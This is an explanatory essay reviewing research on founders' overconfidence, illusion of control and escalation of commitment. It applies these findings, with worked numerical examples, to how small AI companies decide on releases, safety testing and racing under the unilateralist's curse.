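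Founders may overrate their control over some events and underrate it over others, so the question is better asked about particular kinds of events than about control in general. A founder has a great deal of control over whom she hires and which experiments run first, but very little over a rival's release date. If she underrates her control over the first two and overrates it over the third, she will spend effort on things she can't change that she could have spent on things she can.

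### Do people start companies because they don't see the risk?

Starting a company is risky, but in earlier research entrepreneurs didn't seem to have an unusual taste for risk. In *Cognitive Biases, Risk Perception and Venture Formation*, Simon, Houghton and Aquino (2000) suggested that entrepreneurs may not notice how much risk they are taking. The researchers gave 191 MBA students a written case about a venture and asked whether they would start it and how risky it looked. The students also answered several questions meant to detect biases.

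Simon and colleagues asked students to assess a business in a classic Harvard Business School case, which sold contact lenses for chickens to reduce fighting among the birds. The case included both encouraging and discouraging facts about the business. Students who scored higher on illusion of control saw less risk, and those who saw less risk were more willing to start the venture. Students who drew firm conclusions from small samples also tended to see less risk. The researchers called their findings tentative.

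A written case has the advantage that everyone reads the same facts, so private information of the kind Chwolka and Raith describe can't explain why one student sees less risk than another. But the measure of control is weak. *Risk Perception or Self Perception* (Löbler, Maier and Markgraf, 2005) uses the same three questions and prints them. Students rated how far they agreed that they could accurately predict demand for the lenses, accurately predict when larger competitors would enter, and make the venture succeed where many other managers would fail.

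The first two questions are about prediction. People can predict an eclipse without controlling it, so a student who agrees too strongly is showing something closer to overprecision. The third question mostly measures overplacement. Nobody checked the answers against what the students could do, so a high score doesn't prove any illusion.

Löbler and colleagues gave the case to 223 business students in Leipzig and 60 people who had started their first company within the past year. They found the same pattern as Simon and colleagues, and answers to the control questions had a small effect on perceived risk. They also point out that the causation could run the other way, because someone who likes the lens idea may rate its risks lower to be consistent.

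The answers did not predict who had started, or planned to start, a real company. Founders rated the chicken venture slightly riskier than everyone else did, at 4.26 versus 4.04 on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This doesn't refute the theory, since a founder might judge a stranger's chicken business soberly and still overlook the dangers of her own. But it does undermine the practice of treating answers about a case as evidence about founders. Two other measures did predict real ventures. One was whether people saw themselves as entrepreneurs, which is unsurprising for people who had just founded a company. The other was a general belief that one's own actions, rather than luck, decide what happens in life. That belief does concern control, but founders could have acquired it by running a company, and the questionnaire can't show whether it is exaggerated.

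### Traders, managers and inventors

The strongest evidence linking the illusion of control to worse performance at work comes from finance. In *Trading on Illusions*, Fenton-O'Creevy, Nicholson and colleagues (2003) gave 107 people in four organizations a computer task designed to detect illusory control, and compared their scores with their pay and their managers' ratings. Those with a stronger illusion earned less and received lower ratings. The participants worked at investment banks in London, and about half managed traders or held more senior posts, according to Alpha Architect (2014), an investment firm's blog.

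This is better evidence than the chicken case because the task measured behavior and the outcomes were real. It still doesn't show that the illusion caused the poor results. The professionals in this study also see their gains and losses on a screen every day. If they can keep an illusion of control under those conditions, a founder who waits a year for an experiment's result could presumably keep one for longer, though this is a guess.

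Managers may not think of risk as odds. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) compared decision theory with how executives described risk. The executives paid little attention to probability estimates and a lot to whether they would hit critical targets. They also distinguished sharply between gambling, where a person accepts odds set by someone else, and managerial risk-taking, where they expected to improve the odds with skill and information.

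Managers who think they can reduce a risk are often right. A founder who hears that a training run has a 30% chance of failing can run a smaller test first, fix what breaks, and lower that chance. But she goes wrong if she treats every probability as something she can lower, including the chance that the method can't work at any size. March and Shapira show that managers think in a way that makes it easy to confuse the two cases, but not that they usually do.

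Inventors are a closer comparison to startup founders, and many keep spending after experts advise them to stop. Adomdza's (2004) University of Waterloo thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop*, studied inventors who had asked a Canadian agency to evaluate their inventions. Illusion of control and optimism both helped explain why inventors continued, but overconfidence had no significant effect. Measures of overconfidence may therefore miss some of the beliefs that keep people going. People who never ask for such an evaluation might also be harder to persuade.

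### A direct test

A better test would ask a person which outcomes her actions change and by how much, then compare her answers with the record. What matters is the difference between two chances:

$$C = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{she acts}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{she does not})$$

For someone choosing a lottery ticket, $C$ is zero. Two founders might each think their chips have an 80% chance of arriving on time. One thinks the chance would still be 80% if she never called the supplier. She may be too optimistic, but she isn't claiming any control. The other thinks it would fall to 40% without her calls, so she is claiming 40 percentage points of control. The 1985 survey of business owners asked only about the odds of success, so it couldn't distinguish between founders like these.

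Suppose the second founder's company has received 20 deliveries and she called about ten of them. Six of those ten came on time, as did five of the other ten, so her calls seem to raise the on-time rate by 10 percentage points. But the standard error is about 22 points, so 20 deliveries are too few to rule out her estimate of 40. She may also have called mainly about the deliveries in most trouble, which would make the calls look less useful than they are. Choosing at random which deliveries to call about would solve that problem.

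To tell whether her actions affect outcomes, a founder has to compare what happens when she acts with what happens when she doesn't, but busy founders rarely do nothing. Clark and Wohl describe how people come to see a link between their actions and the outcomes when they act often and good outcomes are common. Someone who always presses the elevator's "door close" button always sees the door close, even if the button is dead. A founder who intervenes in everything while money is pouring into her industry is in much the same position.

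Some outcomes have no such record. A company finds out only once whether its new training method works at full scale, so the best available comparison is how often other methods with similar early results later worked. Safety measures fall in between, since a company can test a model with and without them. For routine matters like deliveries, researchers could pool the answers of many founders. With 100 deliveries of each kind, the standard error in the example falls to about 7 points, small enough to distinguish 10 points of control from 40. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI companies.

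## Why do founders persist with failing projects?

A founder who overrates her control may think she can rescue a project that nobody could, but psychologists have mostly explained escalation in other ways. The most famous escalation experiment has not replicated well. Studies of inventors and startups do show people carrying on after strong advice to stop, but it is much harder to show that they were wrong to carry on, because an unbiased founder would sometimes do the same.

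### Five explanations

The main explanations often predict the same behavior, so they are hard to test against each other. They differ most clearly in which founders they predict will persist.

| Explanation | Reason for continuing | Who should persist most |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Stopping would mean admitting a mistake | The person who chose the project, after bad results |
| Loss framing | Continuing offers a chance to win the money back | Someone who still counts the money as a loss and could recover all of it |
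| Sunk cost | Stopping feels like wasting what was spent | Whoever has spent the most, if prospects are equal |
| Nearness to completion | People like to finish things | Someone with little left to do, whatever it has cost so far |
| Reputation | Quitting looks weak or unreliable | Someone whose decision other people will see |

Loss framing is the least obvious of these. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) takes it from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, in which each further dollar of loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose that a loss of $x$ million dollars feels like $-\sqrt{x}$ and a gain of the same size feels like $\sqrt{x}$. The company described earlier has spent $400 million on a model and should stop, because finishing would cost another $200 million for an expected payoff of only $150 million. Suppose this payoff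 is a 25% chance of $600 million.

A founder who counts from the start of the project sees it differently. Stopping means a certain loss of $400 million, which feels like −20. If she continues, she has a 25% chance of breaking even and a 75% chance of losing $600 million:

$$0.25 \times 0 + 0.75 \times (-\sqrt{600}) \approx -18.4$$

She continues because continuing hurts less than stopping. Suppose a new chief executive takes over and measures gains and losses from today. Stopping feels like 0, while continuing, with a 25% chance of gaining $400 million and a 75% chance of losing $200 million, feels like about −5.6. She stops, even though she has the same forecast and the same feelings about money as her predecessor. Arkes and Blumer mention an old racetrack finding that fits this account. Bets on long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many people are behind.

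### Staw's experiment and its replications

In 1976, the organizational psychologist Barry Staw published the classic test of self-justification, described in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025). Staw asked 240 students to make financial decisions for an imaginary company with two struggling divisions. Some students chose which division would receive $10 million, while the others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. All the students then read five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined further, or the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

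Students gave more to the earlier choice if they had made it themselves or if it had done badly, and they gave the most when both were true. Self-justification predicts this pattern because only people who made a bad choice themselves have something to justify.

Two larger replications failed to reproduce the pattern. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, gave a Polish translation of the case to 425 people and analyzed the answers of 365. Who had made the first choice had almost no effect, and people gave more money to the product that was doing well. Białek and colleagues call the second result consistent with Staw, but Staw had found the reverse. People who were better with numbers or more reflective were no less likely to escalate. The researchers left out a step in which Staw's students had to justify their first choice in writing, which could matter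 in a test of self-justification. But if the effect appears only after people write a justification, it would be less useful for explaining what founders do.

Dhanda and colleagues ran the experiment online with 400 people. The table shows, in millions of dollars, how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

| | Own first choice | Someone else's choice |
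|---|---|---|
| Division did well | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Division did badly | 8.4 | 7.0 |

People favored the division they had picked, by about as much as in Staw's experiment. But they favored it at least as much when it had succeeded, and they cut funding after bad results. On average, even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the money.

The remaining effect may have little to do with self-justification. People who chose a division presumably picked the one they thought was better, while the experimenters assigned everyone else a division at random. Someone who liked the consumer division from the start has a reason to keep liking it, whether or not she cares about having been right. Klusowski and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments on choosing boxes. It also applies to founders, who usually start with a higher opinion of their idea than a manager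 who inherits it does.

More recent work also suggests that responsibility does not explain why people persist. *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026) summarizes two experiments by Lee and colleagues (2024), in which people escalated most when pursuing goals they had set themselves, less for goals others had assigned, and least for goals they had inherited. Responsibility for the goal did not explain the difference. Neolabs mostly set their own technical milestones, so if the result carries over, they are in the group most prone to escalation.

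### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine being president of an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor started selling a similar plane that was faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the rest of the research money to finish the plane. When the question was whether to spend $1 million to start developing such a plane, only 10 out of 60 said yes.

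In Arkes and Blumer's study, students who imagined they had already spent the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the others. So a founder may continue both because she hates waste and because her forecast is inflated. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimates led people to continue or helped them feel better about continuing.

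The money already spent may not explain the whole difference between the groups. Students in the first group could get a $10 million plane by paying the last $1 million, whereas the others would get a plane that cost $1 million in total. To address this, Arkes and Blumer asked another group about a new plane costing $10 million. Again 10 out of 60 said yes, but these students would have had to pay ten times as much as the first group. A fair comparison would offer people a nearly finished plane on which they had spent nothing. If they would also pay $1 million to finish it, nearness to completion would explain the result better than sunk cost.

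*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) reports that several researchers have complained of this confusion. Finishing a nearly complete project is often sensible because little is left to pay. In AI research, it is also easy to mistake the share of the budget spent for the share of the work done. A company that has spent 90% of its budget for a new training method may not know whether the work is 90% done or nowhere near it.

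Another of Arkes and Blumer's results looks weaker on inspection. They asked students to imagine having paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for one to Wisconsin, then finding that both were on the same weekend. The students were told to assume they would enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 out of 61 (54%) chose Michigan. In a later version, a radio station offered one of the two trips as a prize, so nobody had paid for anything, and 44 out of 86 (51%) still chose Michigan. Perhaps many students took the higher price as a sign that Michigan was the better trip, despite the instructions.

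The theater experiment is better evidence because it used real money. A university theater randomly charged its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and both discount groups used about 3.3. But the sample was small, and the difference faded in the second half of the season. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, although the $8 group should have attended least if people attend to avoid wasting money.

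Roth and colleagues combined 98 results published between 1976 and 2013 and found clear evidence for a sunk-cost effect overall. They separate decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, from decisions about putting more into a project, which are the kind founders mostly face. The effect was larger among students and young people, who make up most of the laboratory samples, and familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce it.

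Results from more realistic tasks are mixed. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored what the voyage had cost when deciding whether to leave. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same people showed a sunk-cost effect in imaginary scenarios and the opposite effect when they had to act. So founders who say they would finish a failing project in an imaginary scenario may not do so in practice.

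Dislike of waste can also make people spend too little. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine owning a printing company that could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. About 77% would buy it if they had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, but only 53% if they had just spent it on another press. An AI company that has bought expensive equipment for one approach might likewise turn down a better, inexpensive alternative because buying it would make the first purchase look foolish.

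### Reputation and regret

Founders who worry that quitting will damage their reputation may be right. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2022) reports three experiments with 3,888 people. Observers trusted people who stuck with a losing course more than those who quit, and gave them 29% more money. This trust had some basis, since the people who had persisted later returned 15% more than those who had quit.

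People didn't persist more when others were watching, as they should have if they were trying to impress them. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed the expected judgment so thoroughly that they no longer need an audience. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to disprove. The finding that others reward persistence is probably more relevant to an AI founder. She depends on the trust of a few investors and of researchers who could easily work elsewhere, and some of them may have joined because she doesn't give up.

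Anticipated regret can push people to quit, if they fear wasting more money, or to persist, if they fear quitting just before a breakthrough. In two experiments with 302 innovation managers, Nickel and colleagues studied how earlier mistakes change these expectations. After continuing a project too long, managers expected more regret about continuing, and those who were not especially focused on avoiding losses became less likely to escalate. After stopping a project too early, managers expected more regret about quitting, and those who were strongly focused on gains became more likely to escalate. A founder who once dropped an idea and watched a rival succeed with it would fit the second case.

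These effects appeared only in some managers, so they need replication before anyone relies on them. A well-known experiment on regret and escalation has already failed to replicate. When Dhanda and colleagues repeated it with 568 people, neither the possibility of regret nor personal responsibility had the effect originally reported.

### Which explanation matters most?

The most systematic attempt to compare the explanations is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of decades of research on what leads to escalation. *The psychology of project termination*, an article for project managers, draws on this work and notes that researchers have studied sunk cost, self-justification and nearness to completion much more than other factors. The most studied factors may not be the ones that most influence founders.

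Arkes and Blumer also ran the airline experiment with a company called Acme in place of "you", which allows a rough ranking of two of the causes.

| Who decides? | Would finish the plane | Would start the plane |
|---|---|---|
| You are the president | 85% | 17% |
| Acme Airlines | 64% | 5% |

Having a nearly finished project raised the share of people willing to pay by 59 to 68 percentage points. Telling people the company was their own raised that share by 21 points for the unfinished plane and 12 for the new one. Personal involvement seems to matter, but people also recommend finishing a stranger's plane, so self-justification can't be the main cause in this scenario.

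Any such ranking depends on how strongly the experimenters varied each factor. A student who imagines being president of an airline has very little reputation or self-image at stake, while a founder may have told hundreds of people that her method will work. Self-justification could therefore rank low in the laboratory and high in real companies. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* concludes from the 2012 meta-analysis that escalation is several different things, including protecting one's image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and lack of information, and that some of these are fairly rational. So no single remedy is likely to work for all founders.

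### Inventors and founders

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from independent inventors. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) surveyed inventors who had received well-founded advice to stop. Most then stopped spending money on their inventions, but 29% continued, and 51% kept spending time on them.

Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists after the advice, so if a pessimist spent $1,000, a similar optimist would have spent $2,660. Past spending also mattered. An inventor who had already spent $10,000 tended to spend another $10,000. In the earlier thesis, Adomdza also found that inventors who had worked longer on an invention were more likely to discount the expert's advice.

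As in that thesis, inventors' overconfidence in their own judgment had no effect, although they were more overconfident than the general population. This is surprising because such overconfidence should make people discount an expert who contradicts them. Perhaps inventors accept the expert's low odds but expect to be lucky anyway.

Sunk cost is a plausible explanation for the effect of past spending, but not the only one. A new engine costs more to develop than a new can opener, both before and after the evaluation. Rich inventors can also afford to spend more at every stage. Either would produce a correlation between earlier and later spending, even if inventors ignored what they had already spent.

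*Overoptimism and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Firms* (Lowe and Ziedonis, 2006) compares startups and established firms that tried to commercialize university inventions. Excessive optimism did not seem to determine who founded a company. However, startups continued unsuccessful development for longer than established firms did, which Lowe and Ziedonis say is consistent with both excessive optimism and rational decision-making. Many of the inventions made money only after an established firm had bought the startup, so a founder who has no product may be sensibly waiting for a buyer.

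*Reinvestment Decisions by Entrepreneurs* (McCarthy, Schoorman and Cooper, 1993) examined whether owners of small businesses expanded them. Owners were more likely to expand if they had started the business rather than bought it, and also if they were very overconfident. The first result is consistent with self-justification, but expanding a business isn't the same as putting money into a failing one, and people who start companies may be more interested in growth. The second result conflicts with the findings on inventors, probably because expanding a business is a very different decision from ignoring an expert's advice.

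Experience doesn't seem to stop people from persisting with failing projects. Nickel and colleagues summarize a study by Kier and colleagues (2022) in which 216 participants made 36 decisions each. Participants were more likely to persist with a losing project when their team recommended it, and the effect was stronger among experienced entrepreneurs. Bragger and colleagues (2003) found in an experiment with 136 people that those who had succeeded before took longer to leave a failing venture, particularly when the feedback was ambiguous. Many AI founders have a record of success, a team that joined because it believed in the project, and results that are open to interpretation. Nobody has tested whether this combination makes AI founders slower to stop, but these experiments give some reason to expect it.

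### When persisting is rational

An outsider who sees a company miss its targets and keep spending may be missing something. One possibility is that the founder has better information, as Chwolka and Raith argue about starting a company. Another is that she is paying to find out more. Take the company that could spend $200 million for a 25% chance of $600 million. Committing to the whole sum loses $50 million on average. Now suppose that the first $20 million pays for a test that reveals whether the model will work, and that the company can stop if it won't. The expected result is

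$$-20 + 0.25 \times (600 - 180) = 85$$

So the company should continue as far as the test, but not commit to finishing. Being able to decide after seeing the result has what economists call option value, but only if the founder would stop after a bad one. A founder who would carry on regardless still faces the $50 million loss.

Failures also provide information, which can favor either quitting or continuing. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by McAfee and colleagues that past spending is irrelevant only when each further dollar has the same chance of completing the project as the last. Suppose a company knows that exactly one of ten designs works and that each costs $100 million to test. The first test has a 10% chance of success. After six failures, only four designs remain and the next test has a 25% chance, so the company has more reason to continue than when it began.

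More often, nobody knows whether any design works. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a research idea is sound. If it is, each $100 million attempt has a 20% chance of a breakthrough worth $1.5 billion, and otherwise every attempt fails. After $n$ failures the chance that the idea is sound is

$$p_n = \frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n + 1}$$

| Failures so far | Chance that the idea is sound | Expected value of the next attempt |
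|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $150 million |
| 3 | 34% | $102 million |
| 4 | 29% | $87 million |

The company should stop after four attempts. But a founder who does the same arithmetic and starts out 80% sure that the idea is sound will make ten. She spends another $600 million even though she doesn't care about sunk costs, her reputation or having been right. This may be why optimism predicted persistence so well among the inventors.

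A startup may also persist because it has no better project. Suppose a project would return $30 million for another $20 million of work. An established firm should switch if it has a second project that would use the same team and earn a profit of $25 million. A startup with no second project should continue, because it would still earn $10 million. Lowe and Ziedonis would see the startup persist for longer in such a case, even if neither company were biased. A lack of alternatives is a weaker reason for a neolab with $1 billion in the bank to persist, because it could try a different research idea or return the money, although its founders may have less to gain from returning it than its investors do.

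Some researchers defend persistence more broadly. IESE Insight's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* presents an argument by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie that people often can't rank their options, in which case sticking with an earlier choice gives them consistency with no obvious downside. This is reasonable for a founder who can't decide between two research directions and would otherwise keep switching, but not for one who already believes her current direction is worse. CUHK Business School's *Why do we like to cling to failing plans* describes a related idea, that people learn to escalate because long plans usually involve some failures. A habit that works for ordinary plans could still be expensive when each failure costs $100 million.

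### Telling bias from good judgment

The most useful data would be forecasts that founders write down before the results arrive. A founder might record a 20% chance of a breakthrough per attempt and plan to stop after four failures. If she continues after the fourth failure with no new information, optimism about the idea can't be the reason, because her plan already allowed for it. If she follows her plan but founders like her succeed far less often than they forecast, the problem is that their forecasts are too optimistic.

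Researchers could also look for companies with the same prospects but different sunk costs. The price of renting AI chips changes over time, so two companies may pay very different amounts for the same computing power because one signed its contract a few months earlier. If the company that paid more persists for longer with similar results, that would be fairly strong evidence of a sunk-cost effect, because that company has less cash left and should be under more pressure to stop.

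A change of leadership offers another test. If a new chief executive sees the same evidence and quickly cancels projects that the founder had protected, self-justification or loss framing could explain the difference. Researchers have made similar comparisons at banks when new managers took over their predecessors' problem loans. But boards often replace a chief executive because they want projects canceled, so researchers would need cases in which the founder left for an unrelated reason, such as illness.

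Too few frontier AI projects have continued because their founders refused to stop them for their financial results to show whether those founders were overconfident. Suppose founders believe that 10% of such projects will succeed and the true figure is 5%. Among 40 projects, the expected number of successes would be two instead of four. Yet even if the founders were right about the 10%, there would be a 22% chance of two or fewer successes. With samples of this size, an entire industry could overestimate its chances by a factor of two and the results would look like ordinary bad luck.

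## How could these biases change the risks a small AI company takes?

A founder who misjudges a safety risk may never find out, or may find out only after her system has harmed somebody. However, even an unbiased founder can take too much risk, because of competition or because losses fall on outsiders. Nobody has traced an AI founder's bias to a decision about a model, so any link between the two is an inference.

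### From bias to decision

Overestimation mainly affects how much a company stakes on one unproven idea. Suppose that building a new kind of model at full scale costs $800 million and pays $4 billion if the idea works. A $50 million pilot would show whether the idea works, but the delay would let rivals take $400 million of the payoff. The true chance of success is 10%, but the founder thinks it is 70%. The table gives the expected results in millions of dollars.

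| Chance of success | Build at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (true) | −400 | 230 |
| 70% (her belief) | 2,000 | 1,910 |

She skips the pilot, which costs the company $630 million on average. Without the rivals she would have run it even at 70%, so overestimation does the most damage when she is also in a hurry. This could also affect safety, because a company that has bet everything on one system has little money left for testing it and nothing else to sell if the tests go badly.

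Overprecision can lead a company to treat a few good evaluation results as proof of safety. If a company runs 300 tests and sees no dangerous failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would pass all 300 tests about 5% of the time. At a million requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous failures daily. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a dangerous failure. These figures hold only if the tests resemble real use, and people who want to misuse a system will look for requests that nobody tested.

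AI companies also largely assess the safety of their own work. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer picks the risk categories, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. An overprecise founder could make mistakes at each step. There is some direct evidence about developers, though not about founders. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) studied people who build AI agents and found that they lacked resources for assessing risk. Their awareness of risks depended on their own judgment, their experience with earlier systems and what their organization happened to know. This is a shortage of information rather than a bias, but it leaves plenty of room for bias to affect how they assess risk.

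The illusion of control can make a founder too confident that her company can fix problems later. The company has to notice a problem in time as well as repair it. If it notices 60% of serious problems in time and repairs 80% of those, it prevents harm from 48% of all serious problems. A founder who considers only her engineers' skill at repairs will estimate 80%. Her control also depends on how she releases the system. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) once it has published them.

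Long contracts for computing power can lead a company to escalate its commitment to a failing project. If the company can't cancel the contract or resell the capacity, the payments are sunk and another training run seems almost free. But the same chips could test a different idea or check the current model for dangers, so by doing the run the company gives up whatever the best alternative would have produced. A founder who forgets this will continue a failing project even if she has no wish to justify the contract.

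A release that the company has promised to investors creates similar pressure. Suppose the release is due in June and a worrying test result arrives in May. The founder is right to consider the trust she would lose by breaking the promise, but she should ignore the months of work already done. She could ask whether she would release the same system, with the same test results, if nobody were expecting it. If not, she would be releasing it because of the promise, and she should check that keeping the promise is worth the danger.

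### Why a lucky release looks like a safe one

When a new training method doesn't work, the model does badly and the founder can see it. A dangerous model may do no visible harm for years. Suppose there is an even chance that a company's systems are dangerous, and that a dangerous one causes a disaster in 5% of releases. After one release without a disaster, the chance that the systems are dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 49%. After $n$ clean releases it is

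$$\frac{0.95^n}{0.95^n + 1}$$

which is still 37% after ten. A founder who takes ten clean releases as proof of safety has learned much less than she thinks. In practice she has learned less still, because each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the old releases are weak evidence about it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that companies can quickly learn how often common problems occur, but not how often rare catastrophes do. It also describes technology founders as famously overconfident and optimistic, but the supporting research is on startups in general, not AI founders.

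People don't always change course when they get bad news. The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured several patients in the 1980s. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) cites it as a case in which people ignored or discounted incidents because they were overconfident in the design and because operators and regulators assessed risk poorly. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating each near miss as a separate bug.

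### Who bears the loss

Founders and investors usually can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a company is worth $4 billion, and releasing a system now rather than delaying it would add $100 million to its value. The release also has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm to outsiders, which would bankrupt the company and transfer its whole value to the victims.

| | Average gain or loss from releasing now |
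|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$60 million |
| Outsiders | −$460 million |
| Everyone together | −$400 million |

A selfish founder with accurate beliefs would release the system. A well-meaning founder who put the chance of disaster at 0.1% would also release it, because she would expect only $50 million of harm against a $100 million gain. She would decide against the release if she had a better forecast, but the selfish founder would still go ahead.

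Outsiders would probably do even worse than in this example, because most of a startup's value can't easily be turned into cash. Trout asks which AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, but many startups could not, because they mostly own ideas and brands, and their staff can leave.

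Trout expected this to be the main reason for AI companies to take too little care, but concluded that competition and psychology probably matter at least as much. One argument is simply a hunch that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout favors making the major developers insure against catastrophes, partly because overconfident people tend to buy too little insurance. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so the proposal would be good for business.)

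Spending on safety may be unprofitable even without a catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Nobody in the paper's model is overconfident, but the supplier may still spend too little on safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has considered only one company. When there are many, whichever is most willing to go ahead effectively makes the decision. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why such disagreement is a problem even if every developer wants only what is best for the world.

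Suppose that $N$ developers could each release a system that would do more harm than good. Each makes an independent estimate of its value and releases it if the estimate is positive. If each has a chance $p$ of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Even if the developers are unbiased and their estimates of the model's benefits are right on average, the highest of the 20 estimates will usually be too high, and that is the one that leads to a release. The winner of an auction often overpays for the same reason.

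Bias makes this worse. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note that optimism raises the risk of a wrong decision even with only one developer. With 20, a small bias raises the risk substantially. If errors follow a bell curve, a shift of about a third of a standard deviation raises each developer's chance of a mistake from 5% to 10%, and the chance that at least one of the 20 releases the system from 64% to 88%.

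The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but they read the same papers, hire from the same companies and use many of the same tests. The next table shows what happens if their errors overlap and each developer still has a 5% chance of a mistake. In the last column, all 20 developers share their estimates and follow the average.

| Correlation between errors | Each follows its own estimate | All follow the average |
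|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5% |

Correlated errors make it less likely that any developer releases the system, but they don't make any developer more accurate. If all 20 make identical errors, then in the 5% of cases where they are wrong, all 20 judge the system safe and none of them objects.

Sharing estimates helps a great deal when developers have different information, but it doesn't help when they have the same blind spot. The value of shared testing therefore depends on whether it adds evidence. Suppose every developer must pass one outside test that catches the danger 80% of the time, regardless of what the developers believe. If errors are independent, the test cuts the chance of a release from 64% to 13%. But if developers drop their own checks because the outside test exists, the chance is 20%, because nothing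 else stops a release when the test misses the danger.

Developers who can't share information could still correct for the curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each should estimate the system's value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic of the group, since her decision matters only in that case. In their example, the values of possible projects and the errors in judging them both have a typical size of 1. Someone acting alone should go ahead if her estimate is above zero, but each person should require an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two and above 1 in a group of four. A founder who is too sure of her own estimate is unlikely to make this correction, so overprecision could also lead to a bad release in this way.

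The other remedies include a majority vote and deferring to laws or customs. There is a precedent in biology, where American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, and the pause held until they had agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Bostrom and colleagues recognize that a vote among those able to carry out a project can leave out many of the doubters, because people who thought it too dangerous may never have acquired the means. A vote among AI developers would have this flaw, since researchers who think frontier AI too dangerous to build presumably don't found frontier AI startups.

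Some critics think the curse is overstated. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people are wrong to think the curse affects rational agents. That is correct, but founders are still exposed to it if they don't correct for it as rational agents would. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. But they add that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who did harm, and that the curse may have offset an excessive respect for authority. The historical argument seems weakest where a mistake is hard to reverse, as the worst AI accidents would be.

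### Racing when developers disagree about the risk

The developers in that model don't compete, but real developers fear that a rival will get there first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. They race through the "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gains from arriving early but considers only its own share of the added danger.

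| | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts. Gan takes the 75% assumption from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With 25% instead, a common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points rather than 69. The labs in this example all agree about the danger and none is overconfident, so racing doesn't require bias.

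The model also suggests that correcting one founder's overconfidence would reduce the risk only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of their computing power that goes to research only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

Mistaken beliefs matter more in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms choosing how fast to advance AI while safety research improves at a fixed speed. If AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, and pacing, where the leading firm holds back until safety or its rival catches up, is the only one when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen.

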